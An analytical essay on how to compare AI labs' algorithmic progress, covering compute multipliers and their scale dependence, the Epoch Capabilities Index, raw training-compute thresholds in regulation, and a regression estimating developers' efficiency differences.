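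for every C in the function's domain. A multiplier is then the value of f at one particular C.

In this definition, C is the compute of the *old* recipe, and the new model's actual training compute is C / f(C). The difference matters only if f varies with C. In that case, a claim like "5x at 1e26 FLOP" is ambiguous until the lab explains whether 1e26 is the compute it used to train the new model or the compute it calculated the old recipe would have needed.

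If the old recipe's performance levels off, it cannot reach some scores with any amount of compute, so f, the number of times more compute it would need, is undefined for those scores.

In the two-lab example, A's 2x is one point on the function relating A's old recipe to its new one, and B's 6x is one point on the corresponding function for B's recipes. Comparing the labs also requires the function relating their two old recipes, evaluated at the right scale.

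Comparing two labs' multipliers also requires the same measure of performance. Labs often use the loss on held-out text, which depends on the text and on the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into the pieces the model predicts. Gundlach and colleagues left tokenizers and datasets out of their experiments because losses are hard to compare across them. Two labs with different tokenizers and test sets can each measure their own gain properly and still have no common scale.

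### What old recipes look like in experiments

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023, so they rebuilt old recipes and trained models with them.

They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They put an older component back in and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss of 5.3. The gains from modern components were mostly small:

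| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17x |
| Newer encoding of word position (rotary for sinusoidal) | 1.44x |
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Newer optimizer (AdamW for plain gradient descent) | 1.67x |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05x |

Papers that introduce a technique tend to report much larger gains for it than later papers that test it alongside other techniques. Labs' internal estimates probably follow the same pattern.

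Next they checked whether such gains multiply, as most earlier work assumes. They built a "retro" Transformer with four of the old components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that reads text one piece at a time and was standard before the Transformer. The predicted gain from multiplying was 21.7x, and the measured gain was 7.9x.

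They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might work far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping only the engine would then make the modern engine look more valuable than it is.

Each of the compute multipliers that Amodei described comes from a single technique and presumably holds only for the recipe that technique was added to. A rival that adds the same technique to a different recipe may gain more or less from it, or even do worse. The Adam optimizer, for example, helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

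Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes to see whether the gap changed with scale. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and learned from a public collection of web text. After subtracting the loss that even a perfect model would have (they used 1.9), they fitted the remainder with

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

and got an exponent α of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

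The small difference between 0.067 and 0.093 has a large effect. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so it increases about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. It was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and about 26x at a loss of 4.4. The modern Transformer's advantage over the retro Transformer grows only as C^0.045, or about 1.1-fold for every tenfold increase, and Gundlach and colleagues treat that advantage as constant.

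Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale, this time by calculation. In 2020 an influential OpenAI paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised labs with more compute to spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022 DeepMind's *Chinchilla* paper showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a lab wastes by following the older advice. By their formula, switching to the newer rule yields a gain of about 2.6x at 1e16 FLOP, almost nothing at 1e19, and about 7x at 1e23. A lab that compared the two rules using runs of around 1e19 FLOP would have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

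Finally, they included a factor of 2 from the literature for *mixture of experts*, a design in which only some parts of the network work on each piece of text, and calculated the combined gain at the compute that large models used in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM was 3,360x. The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, multiply to about 1,260x, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else multiplies to about 2.7x.

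So most of the measured gain needed bigger training runs as well as new ideas. Forethought, the research group whose newsletter also carried Davidson's essay, illustrates this in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using higher figures from an earlier version of the paper. The changes between 2017 and 2025 give a combined gain of 21,400x if compute grows as it did, but only 155x if it stays at 1e18 FLOP. Two labs that adopted the same techniques could honestly report gains that far apart if they trained at those two scales.

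### The same models against two baselines

The most important result for comparing labs concerns growth over time. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that all use the same recipe, a modern Transformer with mixture of experts. Each model uses more compute than the one before, following the historical trend.

These models' multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. Against an ordinary Transformer without mixture of experts, the multiplier is 2x for every model in the series, so it doesn't grow. Against a Transformer that follows the older advice on model size, the growth rate changes as compute increases.

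The models are the same in every case. The 63% comes from the LSTM getting relatively worse as the runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that researchers could keep measuring rapid progress against a fixed old baseline while current models gain nothing from new algorithms.

Suppose two labs build this same series of models, but one uses the LSTM as its baseline and the other uses the ordinary Transformer. After three years, the first lab's multiplier has grown more than fourfold, while the second lab's has not grown at all. No lab would still use an LSTM, but the same problem arises with any baseline whose curve is less steep than the new recipe's. This problem is one reason to distrust comparisons of labs' yearly rates of progress, even when both labs measured them carefully.

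The figure of exactly zero is less certain than the argument, because it assumes that mixture of experts gives the same 2x gain at every scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute. One puts it at 7x at 1e22 FLOP and the other at 20x at 1e20 FLOP. If they are right, the multiplier would grow against the ordinary Transformer too. An analyst could still get zero growth by choosing mixture of experts as the baseline, since any recipe measured against itself always scores 1x.

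### How much weight the experiments can bear

Anson Ho's review of the field, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated five orders of magnitude, from experiments of at most 1e18 FLOP to conclusions about 1e23. Ho was discussing the earlier version of their paper, but the revised runs are still very small. He adds that scale-dependence may itself depend on scale, so a gap that widens between 1e15 and 1e18 FLOP need not keep widening at the same pace. He also doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper.

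The total is fragile. The earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930x, about twice the revised figure of 3,360x. Gundlach and colleagues also tested making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller than they measured. The total then ranges from 485x to 35,860x if they hold the loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, and from 17x to over 2 million if they hold the coefficient A fixed instead. In all these variations the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the total.

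Another weakness is that old baselines are hard to tune. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and comparatively little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. For example, Gundlach and colleagues started from an LSTM recipe that used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. Turning dropout off improved one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, getting the same improvement from scale alone would take about eight times the compute. If they had kept dropout, the Transformer's multiplier could have come out several times larger.

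They also tried other versions of the baseline, such as a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size. But they acknowledge that there might be "golden" settings that would shrink the gap or change the slopes.

Labs face this problem at least as much as historians of AI do. A lab has good reason to tune its new recipe but little reason to use compute to retune last year's. If it changes its data or hardware without retuning the old recipe, the baseline gets worse and the multiplier goes up. An outsider who sees only the multiplier can't tell whether this happened.

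Similar but messy experiments with somewhat larger models give more evidence that multipliers change with scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used nanoGPT, a small open implementation of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps it took to match the baseline's final loss.

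They expected layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range), rotary position encoding, and FlashAttention (a faster way to do the same arithmetic) to help equally at both sizes. They expected two more efficient forms of *attention* to need scale. Attention is the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate each piece of text to the others.

| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
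|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Those three combined | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The two attention techniques made the small model worse and had little effect on the larger one, which fits the prediction. But the combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent techniques fell by about half, from 3.48x to 1.80x, when the model roughly doubled in size. If these results are taken at face value, a lab that tested those techniques on the smaller model would report almost twice the multiplier of a lab that tested them on the larger one.

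The paper's entries may not all be reliable. Sparse attention in the larger model reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should mean a gain above 1x by the paper's own definition, but the paper lists 0.96x.

 The training runs were also short, since the full-size nanoGPT takes about 600,000 steps to converge.

These experiments also conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' results on whether gains multiply. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65x in the small model and 1.92x in the larger one, close to the combined gains Sanderson and colleagues measured. So combining techniques doesn't always lose most of their separate benefit. Whether it does seems to depend on the techniques and the rest of the recipe.

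Josephson (2025), one of the team, concedes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the division into two kinds of technique is too clean, because scale-dependence comes in degrees. He also notes that the team measured loss, not what the models could do. But he adds that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal the value of techniques that look useless at the sizes other researchers can run. Labs with different amounts of compute may therefore end up with recipes that scale differently.

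Estimates of the multiplier for a single invention, such as the Transformer, can differ widely. Sanderson and colleagues used translation figures from the original 2017 paper to estimate a gain of 20x to 50x over the systems the Transformer replaced. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9x over an LSTM in their smallest comparison, and their fitted curves imply a gain in the thousands at 1e23 FLOP. These estimates differ in task, baseline and scale.

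### Whether leading labs' curves diverge this much

The gap between an LSTM and a Transformer is probably much wider than any gap between two leading labs today, since all the leading labs build on the Transformer. Somewhat reassuringly, Gundlach and colleagues found that the components that changed after 2017 barely affected the slope. They also cite earlier studies that found little difference in slope between optimizers or between several architectures, and theoretical work in which the slope depends mainly on the data.

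Labs train on different data and may use different versions of mixture of experts, whose benefit seems to grow with scale. Some techniques may even become harmful at larger scales. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helped small runs and hurt sufficiently large ones.

Even if the curves diverge, the conversion factor may not change much over the range of compute that matters. In the two-lab example it grows as C^0.15, so it changes by only 18% between two runs that differ threefold in compute. An analyst who knew the factor at the scale of the newest models could treat it as constant for a while. The larger problem is not knowing the factor at all. Assuming it is 1 is risky, because Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found clear differences in efficiency between developers.

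### Measuring again every few months

Davidson comes to scale-dependence through a different question, whether AI that improves its own algorithms could set off an explosion of progress without more computing hardware. To answer it, he needs to know how much recipes improve when compute stays fixed, and he suspects that labs' usual way of measuring overstates the improvement.

In his example, a lab trains a model on 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3e25 FLOP in 2026. The usual method, reading the new model's score off the old recipe's scaling curve, gives a gain of about 3.3x. Davidson proposes another calculation. The lab should train the new recipe on only 1e25 FLOP, the 2025 amount, and then ask how much compute the old recipe would need to match that smaller model. In his example the answer is 2.5e25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5x. (He made up all of these numbers to illustrate the method.)

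The second figure is smaller because some of the new techniques work better in larger runs. Both figures include the gain the techniques give at 1e25 FLOP, but only the first includes the extra gain from using them at 3e25.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months. A technique can inflate the figure only until the next measurement. After that, the baseline includes the technique too, so any further growth in its benefit cancels out.

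In his example, measuring once a year overstates the gain by a third (3.3x instead of 2.5x). If we extend the example so that the lab measures every quarter, its compute grows steadily, and its new techniques arrive evenly over the year, then compute grows only 1.32x between measurements and the total overstatement for the year drops to about 7%. Measuring quarterly therefore works well for tracking one lab.

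Splitting each multiplier into smaller gains doesn't help much when comparing two labs. In the original example, A could reach its 2x through four quarterly gains of about 1.19x each, and B its 6x through four of about 1.57x. The gains still multiply to 2x and 6x, and B's old recipe was still four times worse than A's.

Frequent measurement can make identical labs look different. Labs P and Q, for example, start with the same recipe and train on 1e25 FLOP. Both later adopt a technique worth 2x at 1e25 FLOP and 4x at 1e26, and both end up training on 1e26. P adopts the technique first, measures a gain of 2x, and then scales up. At its next measurement, the technique is already in the baseline, so P records no further gain. Q scales up first and then adopts the technique, so it records a gain of 4x.

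The two labs now have identical recipes and models, but P reports an effective compute of 2e26 FLOP and Q reports 4e26. If each had measured its final model directly against the recipe they both started from, both would have reported 4e26.

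## The case for comparing capability scores or raw compute instead

If two identical labs can report effective compute figures that differ by a factor of two, perhaps nobody should use the measure to compare labs. An analyst could instead make a comparison that needs no baseline, using either the capabilities of the labs' models, regardless of how each lab achieved them, or the number of operations each lab used for training, regardless of the results.

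### One scale for models and benchmarks

Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning they become too easy to tell the best models apart. Labs also don't all report results on the same tests.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by three researchers at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, gets around this by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. The central assumption is

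score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks.

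The team estimated a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5, 2.26 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. On a made-up benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the three models should score about 88%, 69% and 23%. On an easier benchmark with difficulty 0 and the same slope, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 would both score above 99.8%, and the gap between them would almost disappear.

The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

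The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The team therefore fixed the scale by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Because this choice is arbitrary, only differences between models' capabilities can be interpreted, not a single value such as 2.65.

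The formula doesn't contain training compute, release dates or anything about recipes, so an outsider can fit it using test results alone. This is its main attraction for comparing rivals.

### From a score gap to a compute ratio

The same scores can also produce something close to effective compute. For this, the team assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

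C = k × ln(F) + b

The number b stands for the quality of the recipe, and k for how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute. To estimate k, the team needed models that share a recipe but differ in compute, so they used three families of Meta's open models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each.

For two models from the same family, b cancels out and

F_1 / F_2 = exp((C_1 − C_2) / k)

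If the two models come from different labs, the right-hand side gives how many times more compute a fixed recipe with slope k would need to get from the lower score to the higher one. This is a ratio of effective compute, measured against a baseline that both labs share, and no longer the ratio of the compute the two models actually used.

GPT-5 was 0.39 units ahead of Claude Opus 4. The table converts that gap using each family's k and gives the team's estimates of yearly algorithmic progress among the most capable models.

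| Reference family | k | Compute ratio for a gap of 0.39 | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 9x | 5x (2x–10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 7x | 4x (1x–10x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 26x | 20x (7x–50x) |

The yearly gains come from the same arithmetic. With LLaMA as the reference, the recipe term b rose by about 0.30 a year among frontier models, which gives a yearly gain of exp(0.30/0.18), or about 5x. Averaging k over the three families instead gives 6x.

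The smaller k is, the more compute a given gap appears to represent. The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimates but had no strong reason to leave them out. An analyst estimating OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in August 2025 can therefore get 7x or 26x, depending on which of Meta's models they use as the yardstick.

The team also assumed that k stays the same at every scale, which leaves out scale-dependent improvements. They acknowledged this but didn't have enough data to test the assumption. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs are one reason to worry about it. Another is that Meta's reference models are now far below the frontier, and so far from the models they are used to measure.

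Someone who wants to drop effective compute can simply stop before this step. The capability scores don't depend on k.

### Where the leading labs stand

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Google DeepMind funded the original paper, which may be a minor conflict of interest because the index ranks Google's models, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index and publishes the code.

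The top three scores below come from Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. It reported the scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and Gemini 4 Argon's in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The other scores below come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on September 1.

| Lab | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | not given |
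| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | not given |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |

Several of these labs have released stronger models since, so the table exaggerates how far the lower five are behind.

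The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, Anthropic's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress. We can also convert the lead very roughly into compute. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so five points is about 0.21 units. That is about 3x more compute with LLaMA or LLaMA 2 as the reference and nearly 6x with LLaMA 3.1.

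A four-month gap is small compared with the noise in the scores. In the September data, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, both with intervals of about 159 to 165. Scores also change after release, because Epoch refits the whole scale when new results arrive. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November its score was 169, a change more than half the size of Anthropic's lead.

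Epoch has since changed its statistical method so that it can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and that it is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. Such estimates would suit a promise that depends on who is ahead. A lab could commit in advance to treating a probability of 95%, for example, as clear evidence of a lead, which would be more specific than Anthropic's current policy.

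The probabilities depend on treating capability as a single number. But Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, yet trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. The original paper reports a similar result for older models. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. For a commitment about automating AI research, the software engineering score may matter more than the overall score, and the two can rank the labs differently.

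### Training to the test, saturation and unreleased models

Epoch AI accepts that tuning models to the benchmarks inflates some scores, and sees some evidence that developers of open models do it more aggressively. A lab can also publish only its flattering results. Epoch limits this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which list results including those unfavorable to the developer.

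Another defense is to keep the questions secret, because labs can't train directly on questions they haven't seen. *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (Linford, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis now hides 60% of the tests in its Intelligence Index. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, and mistakes seem to be common. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, graded three as flawed and one as verified, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

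Even a high score earned honestly may not carry over to useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. The ranking of labs still holds if every lab's scores overstate usefulness by the same amount, but not if one lab trains to the tests harder than another.

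Stitching benchmarks together partly solves saturation, because harder benchmarks can replace old ones without breaking the scale. But scores near the top or bottom of a benchmark still measure capability poorly. In the formula, going from 97% to 98% takes about ten times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 51%, so a few errors in the answer key can hide a large difference between models or create a false one. According to the original paper, its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because hardly any model had done well on them yet. The index therefore depends on a steady supply of tests that the best models get about half right.

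The objection I would expect a safety-minded reader to care about most concerns unreleased models.

 

An outsider can test only the models that a developer makes available. Developers sometimes give outsiders early access. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's model first when only selected users could use it, and Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. But a lab that wants to keep its progress private can decline to give access, and the models that matter most to a promise about being ahead are often still in training.

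Labs score their unreleased models on their own indexes. According to independent notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few results connect the private tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's internal scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

Google DeepMind described an internal capability index in October 2026. The same month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. An internal index can help answer that kind of question about a lab's own pace, but it doesn't help an outsider compare Google with Anthropic. Each index has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so converting one into the other would require scores for at least two models on both indexes. Even then, the private tests might measure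 different abilities.

### Counting operations

Raw training compute has none of these problems with tests. In principle, an inspector can work it out from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × running time

For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 1e15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1e26 operations. The inspector can calculate this without knowing the architecture, the optimizer or what was in the data. A lab that wouldn't share its training recipe might agree to disclose these figures.

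Lawmakers already use raw compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 1e26, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 uses the same figure.

These laws have left OpenAI with two safety documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, and its scope depends on the compute thresholds in those rules. The company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds.

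The thresholds are complicated to apply because someone has to decide which operations count. An article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind describes the standard method as adding up pretraining and post-training compute. The EU also counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training), but Biden's order did not. Rules typically don't count the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model when a lab distills a smaller one from it.

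In a comparison between labs, these choices can decide the result. Here is a made-up case:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3e25 | 1.5e25 |
| Post-training | 5e24 | 5e24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0 | 1.5e25 |
| Training the teacher model | 0 | 6e25 |
| **Pretraining and post-training only** | 3.5e25 | 2e25 |
| **With synthetic data** | 3.5e25 | 3.5e25 |
| **With synthetic data and the teacher** | 3.5e25 | 9.5e25 |

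Lab A is ahead under the narrowest rule, the labs tie when synthetic data counts, and lab B is far ahead when the teacher model counts too. All three totals are correct. The comparison is even harder when the teacher belongs to another company. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4.

### Epoch's objections and the reply

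Epoch AI makes three objections to compute-based rules, and all of them carry over to comparisons between labs.

The same amount of compute adds much more capability in some stages of training than in others. OpenAI's o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with reasoning training that likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. That training, combined with longer reasoning before each answer, raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 48% to 77%. Epoch thinks that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. A plain sum of compute counts both uses equally, so two labs would look level even if one had used its last 10% far more effectively.

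Labs also spend compute that the rules don't cover. Besides teachers and synthetic data, Epoch points to reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A lab may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including tasks and grading rubrics, and it isn't obvious how a FLOP count should handle that. A count can miss a lot if it leaves out the teacher, since DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

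Finally, what a model can do depends partly on the tools and software people use with it. OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without, and Claude Code makes the underlying Claude model a much better programmer, both without further training. This is a fair objection to a rule about danger, but it favors capability scores over compute less than it might seem to, because benchmark scores also change with the tools, the prompt and the time a model has to think. The results used to calculate the ECI don't all come from the same setup.

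Epoch still suggests using compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and other tests to find out what they can do. A lab roughly settles its compute budget before training starts, an auditor can check it afterwards, and the unit means the same thing at every company. The largest budgets will also probably keep producing the most capable models.

The best argument for raw compute is that it is easier for outsiders to verify. They can check it from records of which chips ran and for how long. Checking effective compute requires the lab's old recipe, its new recipe and the test it used, all of which the lab has reasons to hide and to choose favorably. A crude number that a rival or regulator can verify may be more useful than a refined one they have to trust, especially when the lab reporting it gains from a particular answer. Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains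 most of the differences at the frontier also supports using raw compute.

I find this persuasive for legal thresholds and much less so for close races.

A threshold that is off by a factor of three misclassifies a few models, but the same error in a comparison of two rivals can be larger than the gap between them. Checking raw compute also requires records that outsiders can see. Epoch AI has much less data on training compute for closed models than for open ones, especially for recent models, so the figures for frontier models are mostly estimates, even though anyone could check them in principle.

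### What each measure leaves out

Suppose two labs release models with the same ECI score, but lab A used 1e26 FLOP and lab B used 1e25. The labs are tied on capability, while lab A is ahead by a factor of ten on raw compute. A reader needs both numbers to see that lab B's recipe is ten times as efficient, at least at this level of performance.

That matters for predicting what happens next. If lab B obtains ten times as many chips and keeps its recipe, the LLaMA value of k implies a gain of about 0.41 units, or roughly 10 points on the ECI. At the frontier's recent pace, that is more than eight months of progress. The extra chips would give lab B a clear lead. Someone who followed only the scores would not have foreseen this, and someone who counted only operations would have expected lab B merely to catch up.

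## How much labs differ in training efficiency

The training efficiency of leading labs seems to differ by more than about 1.5x but less than the tenfold gap in the last example. An industry-wide rate of algorithmic progress is accurate enough for most purposes if the gap is about 1.5x, but no method that gives every lab the same multiplier can compare labs that differ tenfold. The evidence is weaker than the most quoted figures suggest, mainly because leading labs keep their training compute secret.

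### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the most direct attempt to measure the differences, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. They then fitted

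logit(score) = constant + β × log10(compute) + period term + developer term + remainder

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where extra points are harder to gain. Models are divided by release date into three periods of nine to twelve months, and all models in a period share a period term, which captures industry-wide improvements. Ten large developers each have their own developer term, which applies to all their models, and the rest are grouped by size into three groups, each with its own term. The remainder is what is specific to each model.

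Because each developer has its own term, the regression avoids the assumption of equal recipes that Whitfill objected to.

The slope β came out at 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. A developer term can then be turned into a compute factor. A developer with term ν scores as well as if it had multiplied its compute by some number M, which means that β × log10(M) = ν, or

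M = 10^(ν/β)

Microsoft's term is 1.407. Dividing it by the slope, 0.789, gives 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60. So a Microsoft model scores as well as a small developer's model trained with about 60 times as much compute. This factor is sensitive to the slope because the slope is in the exponent. If Microsoft's term stays fixed, raising the slope by one standard error reduces the factor to 27x, and lowering it by one standard error increases the factor to 227x.

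Converted the same way, the period terms show that shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first period and the last, or about 3.5x a year, which is close to several of the industry-wide estimates. But the middle period's term is as large as the last one's, so the regression shows no shared progress after mid-2024.

The next table converts the published coefficients for each large developer. The last column uses a separate regression on the 61 of the large developers' 122 models that had above-median compute.

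| Developer | Against small developers (809 models) | Against OpenAI (809 models) | Against OpenAI (61 larger models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.22x | 0.24x |
| Meta | 4.8x | 0.45x | 0.03x |
| Google | 6.2x | 0.59x | 0.25x |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0x | 0.67x | 0.04x |
| Anthropic | 8.7x | 0.83x | 0.57x |
| OpenAI | 10.5x | 1x | 1x |
| xAI | 13.4x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 01.AI | 23x | 2.2x | 0.14x |
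| Microsoft | 60.5x | 5.8x | 0.30x |
| Nvidia | 62x | 5.9x | not given |

In the full sample, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are within about 2.2x of each other, which would support using a single industry-wide rate. Among the larger models, the gap between xAI and Google is 6.6x, OpenAI's advantage over Meta grows from 2.2x to about 30x, and Microsoft goes from almost six times as efficient as OpenAI to less than a third as efficient. One reason for the bigger gaps is that the slope for the larger models is only 0.467, so the same difference in scores converts into a much larger difference in compute.

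The leading labs' factors are also very uncertain. One standard error on OpenAI's term is a factor of 7.5, compared with 1.3 for Microsoft's. The paper's rule for choosing developers seems to imply that it has no more than three models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. (The errors for those three labs probably move together, because all three depend on extending the same line to very large models. If so, the gaps between them are more reliable than their distance from small developers.)

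### What "80 to 90%" refers to

The study's most quoted result is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues got this by decomposing the performance of the best models from the first and last periods. Compute accounts for 77% of performance for the first, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By their figures, compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, far more than their estimates for shared progress (7.5x) or any developer's own techniques (about 60x at most).

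Training efficiency can matter as much as compute when comparing two rivals at the same date, even though compute explains nearly all the progress since 2022. If lab A has twice lab B's compute but lab B's training recipe is twice as efficient, the labs have equal effective compute. The more similar rivals' compute budgets are, the more the comparison depends on their recipes.

The share of variation that developers explain has the same limitation. The paper puts this share at 14 to 18% in the introduction but 14 to 34% in the results section. The wider range appears to cover all four samples that Mertens and colleagues analyzed, and they don't explain the narrower one. The share depends on how much compute varies in the sample. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, so even a tenfold difference between developers would explain only a modest part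 of the variation.

### Guesses about closed models

The compute figures for closed models are the weakest part of the study. Labs rarely publish them, so Mertens and colleagues took parameter counts for 16 models from the *Models Table*, a public list of language models that Alan D. Thompson maintains. Thompson (2026) says he estimates these counts from prices, chip supply, rumors, private contacts and jumps in benchmark scores. When he lists a model at 2 trillion parameters, he means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. xAI's chief executive later confirmed his estimate of 3 trillion for Grok 3.

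But he uses MMLU-Pro as one of his benchmarks for estimating model size. If a high MMLU-Pro score leads him to list a model as large, a regression of MMLU-Pro scores on size will partly reproduce his assumption. This makes closed labs look more similar in efficiency than they may be, because an unusually efficient model looks like an unusually large one.

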